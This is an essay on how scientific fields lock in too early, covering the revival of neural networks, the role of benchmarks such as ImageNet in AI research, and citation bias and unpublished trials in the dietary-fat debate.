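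Researchers may also have been wrong to look for a method that was guaranteed to work. Rosenblatt had a theorem that guaranteed success for one layer, and Minsky and Papert suggested that a similar theorem might be found for larger networks. The method that eventually worked had no such guarantee. If researchers had accepted a method that usually worked, Widrow's experiments in 1962 might have looked more promising.

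### How neural networks came back

Neural network research continued through the 1970s mostly in fields that judged it by different standards. Psychologists and neuroscientists used neural networks to study memory and the wiring of the brain, and didn't need them to outperform conventional programs. Engineers kept working on pattern recognition under other names. Olazaran lists researchers in Europe, the United States and Japan, including the physicist Leon Cooper, but says they worked largely in isolation and far from the main centres of AI.

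In 1979, Geoffrey Hinton and James Anderson organised a small meeting in California to bring some of these people together. A group formed at the University of California, San Diego, in 1981 and held further meetings over the next few years. It included psychologists such as David Rumelhart, who had worked in symbolic AI but was struggling to explain how people cope with errors and incomplete information. Physicists also contributed new ideas, notably John Hopfield, who published a model of memory in 1982 that borrowed from the physics of magnets.

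In 1986, Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams published an influential paper on backpropagation, a way to train networks with several layers. A threshold unit is either on or off, so a small change to a weight usually has no effect on its output and gives no clue about which way to move the weight. Backpropagation uses units whose output rises smoothly from 0 to 1 instead. In a chain with one input x, one hidden unit with output h and one final unit with output y, the effect of the first weight on the error is

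rate of change of error = (y − target) × y(1 − y) × v × h(1 − h) × x

where v is the weight between the two units and the error is half the squared difference between y and the target. The first two factors measure how the error responds to the signal reaching the final unit. Multiplying by v carries this back to the hidden unit, and the last two factors carry it back to the first weight. A computer does the same calculation for every weight in the network, moves each one slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this over many examples.

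Paul Werbos had already described the essential idea in a 1974 doctoral thesis, which AI researchers largely overlooked. So, at least from the mid-1970s, the field lacked a training method partly because researchers hadn't noticed his work.

Neural network research recovered before funding for its rival ran out. According to the National Academies, US federal spending on AI rose from $106 million in 1984 to $274 million in 1988. This included a large DARPA programme that aimed partly to develop expert systems, which apply rules taken from human specialists. *DARPA's Role in Machine Learning* (Alspector and Dietterich, 2020) describes DARPA's later support for neural networks.

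But the revival was slow. Bell Labs began applying neural networks to handwritten digits in the mid-1980s, and a commercial machine for reading cheques used the technology in 1996. The leading AI textbook, first published in 1995, had one chapter on neural networks out of 27. Hinton had moved to the University of Toronto, partly because he objected to American computer scientists' work on missile defence. From 2004, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) funded a programme he led, which kept a small community together while neural networks were still marginal.

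### How locked in was symbolic AI?

Neural networks pass the first check because they were a serious rival at the time. Researchers had built working machines and proved a learning theorem, and Minsky and Papert themselves thought that as many as a hundred groups had experimented with perceptrons. On the second check, ARPA began awarding its large grants years before the book, when symbolic AI had shown only that it could solve well-defined problems. Those results justified a lead, but they were not strong evidence that symbolic AI could reproduce the rest of human intelligence.

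The evidence on the third check, whether funders starved the rival, is mixed. Rosenblatt failed to get large grants from ARPA or the National Science Foundation, but someone who knew his work well doubted that a bigger machine would have helped, and Widrow left for a subject where he was succeeding. It was reasonable for most researchers to leave neural networks in the mid-1960s, but it is harder to defend how few stayed. Training a second layer was a precise problem that everyone in the field recognised and that took little money to work on. As in Kitcher's example, the field could have kept some people on it even if nearly everyone preferred symbolic AI.

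On the fourth check, AI researchers changed their minds quickly once the evidence was overwhelming. In the 2010s, neural networks began to beat other methods by wide margins on shared tests such as ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, and within a few years they dominated the field. This counts against the most severe form of lock-in. But a small minority of researchers did much of the work that made those results possible, and the main centres of AI contributed little to it for most of the 1970s.

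## Why do measurable benchmarks favour some approaches over others?

Neural networks won over most AI researchers by beating their rivals on benchmarks. A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data and a score, which researchers use to compare methods. It can settle a dispute that years of argument have not, but it can also lead a field to neglect an approach whose advantages don't affect the score.

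### One test for everyone

To make a benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, someone collects photographs, labels each with the right answer, and divides them into a training set and a test set. Researchers can use the training set however they like. In a contest, the organisers keep the answers to the test set hidden, and the score is usually the percentage that a finished program gets right. Without a separate test set, a program could get a perfect score by memorising the answers.

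Around 1960, American laboratories working on handwriting recognition each tested their programs on their own samples, so nobody could tell whose method was best. Orr and Kang (2024), in *AI as a Sport*, describe how two researchers at Bell Labs had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, then put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. When the researchers tried a method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, it got only 19.6% of the new characters right. One of the inventors later trained a program on the writing of 40 of these people and tested it on the other ten, which was probably the first use of separate training and test data.

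### How funders came to trust scores

Benchmarks became common in AI after American funders lost confidence in research on language. In 1966, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) of the US National Academy of Sciences reported that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation" (quoted in Hirst, 2013). The committee recommended funding computational linguistics instead, but its report's best-known effect was to end government funding for machine translation.

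The committee's chairman, John Pierce of Bell Labs, attacked speech recognition in a letter to an acoustics journal three years later. "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour," he wrote. He also complained, more usefully, that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, so nobody learned anything from them. In *Fred Jelinek* (2010), an obituary of the speech researcher, Liberman recalls that most American companies and universities then either left the field or restricted themselves to very limited problems.

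Jelinek's group at IBM was an exception. It compared algorithms on fixed training and test data, using an automatically calculated score. Charles Wayne adopted this idea when he started a new speech programme at DARPA in 1986. Under his "common task method", every team worked on the same task with the same data and measure of success. A neutral government agency ran the tests. According to Linguistic Data Consortium's *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018), the teams also had to explain their methods to DARPA and to one another when the results came out.

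Benchmark scores appealed to DARPA because they made research easy for outsiders to assess and compare. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, cite a history of DARPA's computing programme in the 1980s, when its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work they were funding. Grantees avoided embarrassing one another at meetings, so a manager had to go by "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Liberman adds that steadily rising scores helped justify decades of funding, even before anyone had a commercially successful product. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, believe that no other kind of programme could have won funding in the United States at the time.

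DARPA's first speech recognition contest, in 1987, had two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a rule-based system. The company BBN Technologies entered one that used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method that learns from recordings how likely one speech sound is to follow another. The BBN system transcribed slightly more words correctly. Five more teams joined the next year, and the BBN system won by a clear margin. One of the BBN scientists said that linguists had dismissed such methods as "dumb engineering". Although DARPA had supported symbolic AI for two decades, its contest helped statistical methods displace rules in speech research.

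### Approaches that don't score well

A benchmark score can lead funders to choose the less valuable approach. Suppose approach A is worth 10 and approach B is worth 15. A's main strength is accuracy, so the score captures 80% of its value. B's main strength is that people can understand how it reaches its answers, so the score captures only 30% of its value. A scores 8 and B scores 4.5, so a funder who relies on the score will choose A, even though B is worth 50% more.

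The ranking goes wrong because the test captures much more of one approach's value than of the other's. If it captured 30% of each, A would score 3 and B 4.5, and B would win even though the test missed most of what matters. A more precise version of the same test wouldn't help, because the scores are already correct.

Funding can then hide the mistake. If A wins a grant that raises its value by 2 a year, after three years it is worth 16 and B is still worth 15. Someone comparing them at that point would correctly prefer A, but B would be worth 21 if it had received the grant instead.

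The Netflix Prize scored entries on accuracy, but not on the cost of running them or their value to the company's later streaming business. In 2006, Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own system. More than 50,000 people took part. The team that won in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used the full solution because the extra accuracy did not seem worth the engineering effort. By then, Netflix had also started streaming films and cared more about what people would watch than about how they would rate it.

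### ImageNet and the 2012 result

In 2007, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li began building ImageNet, which eventually contained 14 million photographs in nearly 22,000 categories. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that colleagues doubted the algorithms of the day would benefit from so much data. One mentor told Li she had taken the idea too far. From 2010, she ran an annual contest with a smaller set of about 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories.

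The winners in 2010 and 2011 used support vector machines, which separate categories by finding the boundary with the widest gap on either side. The 2011 winner was barely better than the 2010 winner. In 2012, Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered AlexNet, a neural network with eight layers. The contest counted an answer as correct if the right label was among a program's five best guesses, and AlexNet was wrong about 15% of the time, compared with about 25% for the 2011 winner. Koch and Peterson report that it also beat every other 2012 entry by more than ten percentage points.

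AlexNet was designed much like the networks Yann LeCun had built to read cheques in the 1990s, but it had 60 million adjustable weights, compared with 60,000 in a network LeCun described in 1998. Its developers trained it on two graphics cards made for video games, which did the calculations hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor. The large dataset mattered as much as the hardware, because a network that size needs many examples to learn from.

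Neural networks therefore lost to support vector machines when data and computing power were scarce, and beat them when both were plentiful. Both results correctly showed which method was more accurate at the time. But researchers also used the earlier results to decide which method was worth working on, and for that purpose the results were misleading. If Li had listened to her mentor, the evidence for neural networks would probably have come later, even though the method was ready.

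### From a contest to a monoculture

Koch and Peterson divide the history of AI into three eras. From 1956 to 1987, rival schools pursued different ideas of intelligence and had no agreed way to judge one another's work. From 1987 to 2011, benchmarks provided a shared way to do so. After 2012, the field became what Koch and Peterson call an "epistemic monoculture", in which the main approach was to build ever larger neural networks and the main standard of success was accuracy on benchmarks.

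The evidence comes from archives, 45 interviews with people in universities, companies and government, and about 90,000 papers from 14 leading publication venues between 1993 and 2018. Keyword searches of the papers were used to estimate how many came out over time on each of five approaches. Papers on deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, increased sharply in 2013. The rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat, so their share of a fast-growing field shrank.

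This keyword count is good evidence that one approach came to dominate, but weaker evidence that it crowded out the others. A flat number of papers on the older approaches could mean that they kept their researchers while most newcomers chose deep learning. Lock-in also requires that the other approaches deserved more work, which a keyword count can't show.

Koch and Peterson's own history suggests that benchmarks alone don't produce a monoculture. For about 25 years, benchmarks coexisted with many different methods, including decision trees, support vector machines and neural networks. None of these was far ahead on accuracy, and reviewers also cared about other qualities. Papers often included a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples, so a method that learned from little data could stand out. Later papers mostly replaced these graphs with tables that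 compared only accuracy.

After 2012, one approach kept improving as people gave it more data and computing power, and a few large companies could afford both. Google, Microsoft and Meta spent at least $20 billion on AI research in 2022, while the US government spent just over $6 billion. For a researcher who needed a record score to publish, the safest plan was to start from the current best network and improve it slightly. A scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computation was the easiest option because, unlike a new idea, it guaranteed some improvement.

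A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, puts more weight on feedback between benchmarks and deep learning. Benchmarks rewarded accuracy, and large networks excelled at it. Large networks are also hard to understand, so reviewers found it harder to judge them in other ways and relied on benchmarks even more. This resembles Arthur's model of competing technologies, in which each adoption of a technology makes further adoption more attractive.

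Koch and Peterson credit the monoculture with extraordinary progress, and they consider it unanswerable whether a monoculture produces knowledge better than ordinary basic research does. The drawbacks they describe are that large networks use a lot of electricity and data and are hard to explain. Their history ends in 2021, and the same approach has since produced far more capable systems, which strengthens the case that it earned its lead. Still, a field with more varied standards might have made AI easier to understand by now.

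### A few datasets, from a few places

A field can also narrow in the tests it uses. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 26,691 papers on 133 machine learning tasks, such as recognising faces or judging the sentiment of a text. For each task, they measured how unevenly researchers used the available datasets with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income:

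G = (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ| over all ordered pairs of datasets) / (2n × total number of uses)

Here xᵢ is the number of times researchers used dataset i, and n is the number of datasets. Koch and colleagues multiplied the result by n/(n − 1) to correct for small samples. The corrected figure is 0 if researchers use every dataset equally and 1 if they all use the same one. For example, if researchers use a task's five datasets 60, 15, 15, 5 and 5 times, the corrected figure is 0.60.

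The median task in 2020 had that same figure. After allowing for the size and age of each research community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020. For language tasks, the trend was weaker, and whether it rose or fell depended on the statistical model. Across all tasks, datasets from just twelve institutions accounted for more than half of dataset use. *LAND* (2026) found a similar pattern in neuromorphic computing, which builds computers inspired by the brain. The median paper in that field over ten years cited only one dataset.

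Researchers often borrowed datasets made for other tasks. These accounted for about 72% of dataset use in the typical computer vision community, and only 7.5% of papers on image generation tested their methods on data designed for it. A borrowed dataset can still be suitable, but the more researchers rely on familiar datasets, the less likely they are to notice a method whose strengths those datasets don't test.

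There are also good reasons for concentration. Researchers need to use a benchmark many times to tell whether it is good, and only a few institutions can afford to collect millions of examples or have access to private data such as medical records. The data came from Papers With Code, a catalogue that anyone could edit and that covered recent papers better than older ones. However, checks showed that the main result did not depend much on how the data were cleaned or modelled.

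Researchers can use the same dataset and still use different methods. In 2012, the neural network's victory was so hard to dispute because everyone in the contest used ImageNet. Concentration on a few datasets is therefore more likely to lock in a framing of the problem than a hypothesis. Researchers can try any method, as long as it solves the problem in the form the dataset gives it.

### The case for benchmarks

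The strongest argument for benchmarks is that they let people without prestige prove an established school wrong, as happened with hidden Markov models in 1988 and AlexNet in 2012. In both cases, experts in the dominant approach had reasons to dismiss the newcomers, and peer review would probably have taken much longer to change their minds. A contest also makes a field easier to join, because newcomers don't have to collect their own data or persuade anyone that their test is fair. A talk abstract from AAAS (2011), the American science association, suggests that easier entry and faster communication may have mattered more than DARPA's original aim of preventing fraud.

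The computer scientist Moritz Hardt defends benchmarks on scientific grounds in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. He accepts most criticisms of them, including that they narrow research and serve the interests of large companies. He also points out that machine learning researchers ignored the standard statistical advice to lock the test data away. They put it online and tested their models on it repeatedly, which should have led them to choose methods that happened to suit those particular examples.

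Model rankings mostly held up across datasets. CIFAR-10, which has tiny images in only ten categories, ranks popular models in much the same order as ImageNet, and models that do better on ImageNet generally do better on other datasets too. Researchers also built a dataset called ImageNot from messy web images, matching ImageNet in size but making it as different as they could in other ways. When they trained the main models of the ImageNet era on it from scratch, the models finished in the same order. Their accuracy, however, often changed a lot from one dataset to another. Hardt concludes that benchmarks are useful mainly for ranking models, and much less for predicting how well a model will perform elsewhere.

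This fits the example of approaches A and B. A ranking can stay the same despite a large change in the scores if every model gains or loses by a similar amount. But these comparisons all involved neural networks classifying images. The results therefore show that a benchmark can rank similar approaches reliably, but not that it can fairly rank approaches with different strengths, which is the comparison that matters most for lock-in.

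Hardt thinks rankings are less reliable for language models. Companies train these models on huge amounts of internet text, so one model may have seen more material like the test than another. He suggests training every model on the same relevant examples before the test so that they are equally prepared.

Another problem is that benchmarks for language models often combine many tasks into one ranking, and the order of two models can then depend on which other models are included. Suppose model X beats model Y on two tasks and Y beats X on a third. If the organisers add up each model's ranks and the lowest total wins, X beats Y by 1 + 1 + 2 = 4 to 2 + 2 + 1 = 5. Now they add two weak models that lose to both on the first two tasks but come between Y and X on the third. X's total rises to 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 while Y's stays at 5, so Y wins, although neither model has changed. Hardt reports that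 adding weak models can reorder the leaders on popular benchmarks.

### When a benchmark breaks lock-in and when it creates it

A benchmark is most likely to break lock-in when rival schools want the same result but disagree about how to get it. Both teams in the 1987 speech contest wanted to transcribe words correctly, so the losers could not easily call the result irrelevant. Kuhn's electricians would have had more trouble finding a fair test, because a test of conduction would have favoured one school and a test of repulsion the other. Outsiders must also be able to afford to compete, as the Toronto team could with its two graphics cards.

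The same benchmark can later protect the winners. Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, point out that an established method has years of tuning, software and expertise behind it, which a new method has to match before its score looks respectable. In their example, machine translation, researchers were trying neural networks by 1997, but statistical systems led until neural ones became competitive around 2014. Much of the delay came from waiting for better computers and more data, and neural translation did score well on the benchmarks once it worked. Still, few people had a reason to develop it while its scores were poor.

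Church, who helped bring statistical methods back into language research around 1990, has described how those methods became dominant. At first, he and his colleagues wanted only "a seat at the table". A decade later, papers without an evaluation section were unusual, and he thought little room was left for any other kind of work.

Lotfi and colleagues use the term "exaptation tax" for what is lost when researchers neglect ideas that might later prove useful for something else. In biology, an exaptation is a trait that takes on a new function. One of their examples is weaker than they suggest. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, an influential way to generate images, did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough for the conference, but the conference accepted it. All their examples are also ideas that eventually succeeded.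 Ideas that were abandoned because of benchmarks would be better evidence, but nobody knows what they would have achieved.

The main proposal is to keep benchmarks but add other kinds of evaluation, along with long-term funding and places to publish work that doesn't fit a leaderboard. To see why this could help, suppose a second test in the invented example captures 20% of A's value and 70% of B's. A scores 2 on it and B scores 10.5, so a funder who supported the winner of each test would fund both approaches. A funder who added the scores would fund only B, which leads by 15 to 10. The totals are accurate here only because the two tests together happen to capture everything of value. Real funders can't know whether their tests do this, so separate awards are safer.

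A second benchmark is useful only if it measures something new. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) found that many of the benchmarks AI developers highlight when they release models are presented as broad tests of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science, especially mathematics. A long list of such results can look more varied than it is. For AI systems that assist with research, *How Artificial Intelligence Steers the Course of Science* (Spelda and Stritecky, 2026) recommends benchmarks whose scores are hard to predict from existing tests. This is a sensible check, but random scores would also pass it, so a benchmark must also measure what it is meant to measure.

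Others want more standardisation. *Position: Benchmarking Is Broken* (2025) calls for one unified framework, with tests that are continuously updated and checked for quality. This could make it harder for developers to game the tests or report only their best results. But if the framework didn't measure approach B's strengths, every funder who relied on it would miss them. Updating the tests also may not sustain progress. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that progress can stall after a few rounds of adding examples chosen to defeat the current models.

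Benchmarks are riskiest when researchers haven't agreed what success means. People can easily agree on whether a photograph shows a dog, but Lotfi and colleagues argue that whether an AI system is safe or interpretable depends on criteria that people still have to work out. If one group turns its criteria into a popular benchmark first, other researchers may adopt those criteria because they need a score to publish, before anyone has shown that the criteria are right.

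## Did nutrition science settle on dietary fat too early?

Heart disease takes decades to develop, so researchers often judge a diet by its effect on blood cholesterol, which they can measure within weeks. Critics argue that reliance on this measure, together with selective citation and food industry money, led nutrition scientists to blame saturated fat (plentiful in butter, cheese and fatty meat) long before the evidence justified it. The official advice did come early. Later research has confirmed much of the reasoning behind it, but the advice to eat less fat of every kind has held up worst.

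### Three links in a chain

The diet-heart hypothesis has three links: saturated fat raises low-density lipoprotein (LDL) cholesterol, LDL cholesterol causes heart disease by building up in artery walls, and eating less saturated fat therefore prevents heart disease.

The third link needs its own evidence even if the first two are true, because a change of diet may lower LDL too little to matter, or the food people eat instead may harm them in some other way. The drugs for irregular heartbeats, for example, killed people even though they steadied the heartbeat.

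The first link is the least controversial. In the 1950s, Ancel Keys, a physiologist at the University of Minnesota, fed men carefully controlled diets and measured their cholesterol. *Linoleic Acid*, a review of research on the main polyunsaturated fat in vegetable oils, gives the equation he arrived at:

change in cholesterol = 2.7 × change in saturated fat − 1.3 × change in polyunsaturated fat

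Cholesterol is measured in milligrams per decilitre of blood (mg/dL), and each fat as a percentage of total calories. Someone who switches 5% of their total calories from saturated to polyunsaturated fat should therefore see their cholesterol fall by 20 mg/dL, or about a tenth of a typical level. Keys measured total cholesterol because laboratories did not yet routinely measure LDL.

### From a graph to official advice

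In 1953, Keys published a graph of six countries in which deaths from heart disease rose steeply with the share of fat in the diet. Jacob Yerushalmy and Herman Hilleboe replied in *Fat in the diet and mortality from heart disease* (1957) that figures existed for 22 countries. Across all 22, the relationship was much weaker, and animal protein predicted heart disease deaths about as well as fat did. Countries that ate more fat also had fewer deaths from other causes, which suggested that the figures partly reflected wealth or the way doctors filled in death certificates.

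The Seven Countries Study, which Keys started in 1958, followed nearly 13,000 middle-aged men and recorded their heart attacks directly. Popular accounts often confuse it with the earlier graph and claim that Keys picked seven convenient countries out of 22. In the study, the groups that ate more saturated fat had much more heart disease. Men on Crete ate about as much fat as Americans did, mostly as olive oil, but had very little heart disease, so fat in general no longer seemed a likely cause. The study was still weak evidence that saturated fat caused heart disease, because it compared only 16 groups of men who differed in many other ways.

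The main rival explanation was sugar. John Yudkin, a physiologist in London, pointed out in 1957 that British heart deaths had risen more closely with the number of radio and television sets than with any food. He came to think sugar was a more likely cause than fat, and in the 1960s he reported that heart attack patients had eaten far more of it than other people. Britain's Medical Research Council could not confirm this in a larger study in 1970. Keys objected that the link between sugar and heart disease in his own data disappeared once he adjusted for saturated fat. But his data covered only 16 groups, too few to separate the effects of two foods that rich countries tended to eat together.

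Officials issued advice on dietary fat before trials had settled any of this. The record for people who already had heart disease comes mainly from Leng (2018), *A network analysis of the propagation of evidence*.

| Year | Advice | Trial evidence at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1961 | The American Heart Association advised people who had had a heart attack to eat less saturated fat and somewhat more polyunsaturated fat | No randomised trial had tested this in heart patients |
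| 1977 | A US Senate committee set national goals for eating less fat and saturated fat | Four small trials in heart patients, one of them favourable, and mixed results from trials that included healthy people |
| 1980 | The first Dietary Guidelines for Americans gave similar advice | Much the same, as two further trials had finished in 1973 but not published their full results |
| 1984 | A National Institutes of Health (NIH) panel advised everyone over the age of two to get at most 30% of calories from fat and less than 10% from saturated fat | The same four trials in heart patients, plus a large new drug trial in which lowering cholesterol reduced heart attacks |

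The favourable trial, in Oslo, found fewer repeat heart attacks but no significant difference in overall deaths. The other three found no clear benefit. Leng cites a 2015 analysis by Zoë Harcombe and colleagues, which concluded that the trials available in 1984 did not support that year's advice for anyone, with or without heart disease.

Those trials were not good evidence against the advice either, because the four had only about 1,150 patients between them. Researchers in Minnesota who planned a trial in the 1960s calculated that they needed between 2,490 and 11,645 people to be fairly sure of detecting a benefit within five years. Trials of heart patients need fewer people because heart patients have more heart attacks, but so few people on several different diets was still a weak test. The NIH considered a much larger trial but decided it would cost too much.

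Advocates of the advice could reasonably argue that heart disease was the leading cause of death in the United States and that waiting could also do harm. Their argument depended on the new diet being harmless, which nobody had tested.

### Which trials did reviewers cite?

Uffe Ravnskov, a Danish doctor and prominent critic of the hypothesis, was among the first to measure citation bias in any field. In *Cholesterol lowering trials in coronary heart disease* (1992), he compared 22 trials and found that other researchers had cited the supportive ones almost six times as often as the rest. That ratio alone doesn't prove bias, since a large and careful trial deserves more citations than a small one.

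Leng's study is more convincing because it covers only four trials, all with similar methods and published in major journals. He adapted Greenberg's citation-tracing method and applied it to 62 reviews that discussed the four trials between 1969 and 1984. Of these, 28 concluded that the trials supported a change of diet, 17 concluded that they did not, and 17 reached no clear conclusion. All 28 supportive reviews cited the Oslo trial, and 23 of them cited none of the other three. The 17 critical reviews were selective too, but less so. Five cited only unfavourable trials, and three cited only Oslo but interpreted it differently from its author.

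Only nine reviews cited all four trials, and six of those reached no clear conclusion. Reading all the trials may have made people less certain, or people without a strong opinion may have read more thoroughly. Leng accepts that he cannot tell from his data which explanation is right.

The distortion was milder than in the literature on beta amyloid in muscle, where contrary papers got only 6% of the citations. Here the three unfavourable trials received 64 citations in total, compared with 57 for Oslo, so anyone who read a few reviews would have come across them. Critics also wrote more of the reviews over time, with four of the 28 published up to 1975 and 13 of the 34 published after that. Researchers were therefore more openly divided in the years before the NIH conference, which most people took as the end of the argument. Official advice seems to have closed the dispute while researchers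 were still arguing in the journals.

Research on salt is similarly divided, but neither side has won. Ludovic Trinquart, David Merritt Johns and Sandro Galea, in *Why do we think we know what we know?* (2016), examined 269 reports on whether eating less salt improves the health of whole populations. About half supported the idea and a third contradicted it. Authors were roughly 50% more likely to cite a report that agreed with them than one that didn't. Systematic reviews are meant to collect all the relevant studies, but a study included in one review had less than a one in three chance of appearing in another. Two camps that rely on different studies can each sincerely believe that the evidence supports them.

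### The Minnesota Coronary Experiment

Reviewers can't cite unpublished results. The largest trial of the diet-heart hypothesis ran from 1968 to 1973 in six state mental hospitals and a nursing home in Minnesota. Ivan Frantz led it, with Keys as his deputy, and the government paid for it. The hospital kitchens gave about half of the 9,423 patients a diet in which corn oil replaced about half of the saturated fat, and gave the rest a similar-looking diet high in saturated fat. Neither patients nor staff knew which diet each patient was eating.

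The researchers presented some results at a conference in 1975, and a student analysed the deaths in a master's thesis in 1981, but no journal article appeared until 1989. That article reported no benefit from the corn oil diet. *The Lipid–Heart Hypothesis and the Keys Equation Defined the Dietary Guidelines*, a review critical of the hypothesis, gives the rates of heart attack and sudden death as 27.2 per 1,000 person-years on corn oil and 25.7 on the ordinary diet. Frantz later told the journalist Gary Taubes that the team had been disappointed by the results.

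Decades later, Ramsden, Zamora and colleagues (2016), in *Re-evaluation of the traditional diet-heart hypothesis*, recovered some of the raw data from old magnetic tapes and boxes of paper. The data supported the first link. Among patients who stayed on the diets for at least a year, cholesterol fell by 13.8% in the corn oil group and 1.0% in the other group. Among patients who ate nearly all their corn oil meals, it fell by 18%, almost exactly what Keys's equation predicted.

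The third link did not hold up, because the corn oil group had no fewer deaths. The finding that attracted most attention was that each 30 mg/dL fall in a patient's cholesterol was associated with a 22% higher risk of death. This does not by itself show that lowering cholesterol kills people, because it is not a comparison between the two randomly assigned groups. Serious illness can lower cholesterol, and the relationship was similar in the group whose diet had hardly changed, which suggests that illness was at least partly responsible. The relationship also appeared only in patients over 65. It remained after Ramsden and colleagues adjusted for changes in weight and blood pressure, but those two measures would miss many illnesses.

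They also found records for 149 of the 295 autopsies. In these records, 41% of the patients on corn oil had had at least one heart attack, compared with 22% of the others. They called this result provisional because about half the records were missing.

Walter Willett, a nutrition researcher at Harvard University, dismissed the reanalysis as a historical footnote in a letter to the *BMJ*, which had published it. Mental hospitals were discharging many patients at the time, so three quarters of the participants had left within a year and only 17% remained after two. That is too short a time to expect much effect on arteries. The diet also contained more corn oil than any official body recommended, in artificial meat, milk and cheese, and probably lacked omega-3 fats, another kind of polyunsaturated fat. The main result had already been in print since 1989.

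Willett is right that the trial can't show what decades on a different diet would do. He is less convincing when he credits the switch from saturated to polyunsaturated fat as probably the most important cause of the fall in American heart deaths since the 1960s, because smoking also declined and medical treatment improved. His criticisms also don't excuse the 16-year delay in publishing the disappointing result, during which officials wrote the 1980 guidelines and the NIH held its conference. Prompt publication would have shown how uncertain the evidence was, though it would not have refuted the hypothesis.

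A smaller trial in Sydney had a similar history. It gave safflower oil and margarine to men who had recently had heart trouble. According to *Analysis of 26 Studies of the Impact of Coconut Oil*, 17.6% of the 221 men in this group died, compared with 11.8% of the 237 others. The researchers published the overall deaths in 1978, but no review cited them until 1985, and the deaths from heart disease went unpublished until Ramsden's group recovered the data in 2013. *Saturated fats, dairy foods and cardiovascular health* cautions that the trial had many weaknesses.

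### Did the sugar industry decide the question?

In *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (2016), Cristin Kearns, Laura Schmidt and Stanton Glantz used company letters to show that a trade group, the Sugar Research Foundation, paid Harvard nutritionists $6,500 in the mid-1960s (about $50,000 in 2016 money) to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. The foundation chose the topic, supplied articles it wanted discussed and saw drafts. The review was published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967 without mentioning the payment. It criticized studies that blamed sugar more harshly than those that blamed fat, and recommended changing only the fat in the diet to prevent heart disease.

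Johns, who had worked on the salt study, and Gerald Oppenheimer disputed the larger story in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?* (2018). They argued that industry funding was normal in nutrition research at the time, that the Harvard group had also taken money from the dairy industry, and that its members already held the views in their review.

The dates support them. Frederick Stare, who ran the Harvard department and was one of the review's three authors, had already helped write the American Heart Association's 1961 advice on fat, as had Keys. The sugar industry found scientists who already agreed with it, as in industrial selection, but one payment to an already prominent group is unlikely to have changed which side was winning. Yudkin's larger problem was that others couldn't reproduce his findings. The letters are good evidence that the review was biased and that readers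 should have known who paid for it, but weak evidence that research on sugar would otherwise have taken a different course.

### The evidence now

Scientists have since tested the second link, that LDL causes heart disease, in two ways that Keys could not. The first compares people who inherit gene variants that keep their LDL low throughout life with people who don't. Because these variants are passed on more or less at random, the comparison resembles a trial that starts at conception. The second uses statins, ezetimibe and the newer PCSK9 inhibitors, which are drugs that lower LDL in different ways. All of them prevent heart attacks roughly in proportion to how much they lower LDL, so a side benefit of one drug can't easily explain the result.

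That LDL causes heart disease is one of the best-supported causal claims about chronic disease. *Low-density lipoproteins cause atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease* (Ference et al., 2017) compares the evidence from statin trials and genetic studies. For each reduction of 39 mg/dL in LDL, about five years of statin treatment lowers the risk of heart disease by about 22%, while inherited variants lower it by about 54%. The difference makes sense if damage accumulates over a lifetime, because the variants lower LDL from birth.

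These figures also suggest why the third link is so hard to test. If people who get 12% of their calories from saturated fat cut it to 10% and eat polyunsaturated fat instead, Keys's equation predicts that their cholesterol will fall by 8 mg/dL. If all of that is LDL and the change has no other effects, their risk should fall by about 5% over five years and by about 15% over a lifetime. A 5% reduction would lower a 4% chance of a heart attack in the next five years to 3.8%. A trial would need nearly 300,000 people to have the usual 80% chance of detecting that difference.

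The existing trials are much smaller, but most tested larger changes in diet. A 2020 review by Lee Hooper and colleagues for Cochrane, an organisation that produces systematic reviews, pooled trials lasting at least two years. People who ate less saturated fat had 17% fewer cardiovascular events, such as heart attacks and strokes, but little or no difference in deaths. Trials that lowered cholesterol more tended to prevent more events, as the hypothesis predicts. The Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics (2023) similarly found fewer cardiovascular events overall but no significant effect on deaths or on coronary events taken separately.

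The largest recent review is *Effect of Interventions Aimed at Reducing or Modifying Saturated Fat Intake* (2025), by Jeremy Steen and colleagues, which covers 17 trials with 66,337 participants. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to systematic review study looking at saturated fat intake*, Tom Sanders of King's College London said it found a significant benefit from polyunsaturated fat for people at high risk and none for people at low risk. Nita Forouhi of the University of Cambridge thought five years was too short for the low-risk group. She also objected to including the Women's Health Initiative, by far the largest trial, because it tested a diet low in all fats, with carbohydrates rather than polyunsaturated fat replacing saturated fat.

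Much of the remaining disagreement comes from choosing which old trials to count. In 2017, the American Heart Association relied on four core trials to conclude that replacing saturated fat with polyunsaturated fat prevents heart disease. CSPI (2025), an advocacy group that supports limits on saturated fat, describes the four as high-quality randomised trials. But one of them, in two Finnish mental hospitals, assigned diets to whole hospitals, and Leng left it out because he did not consider it randomised. In another, in Oslo, the treated group also received large amounts of sardines and cod liver oil. The Association left out the Minnesota and Sydney trials.

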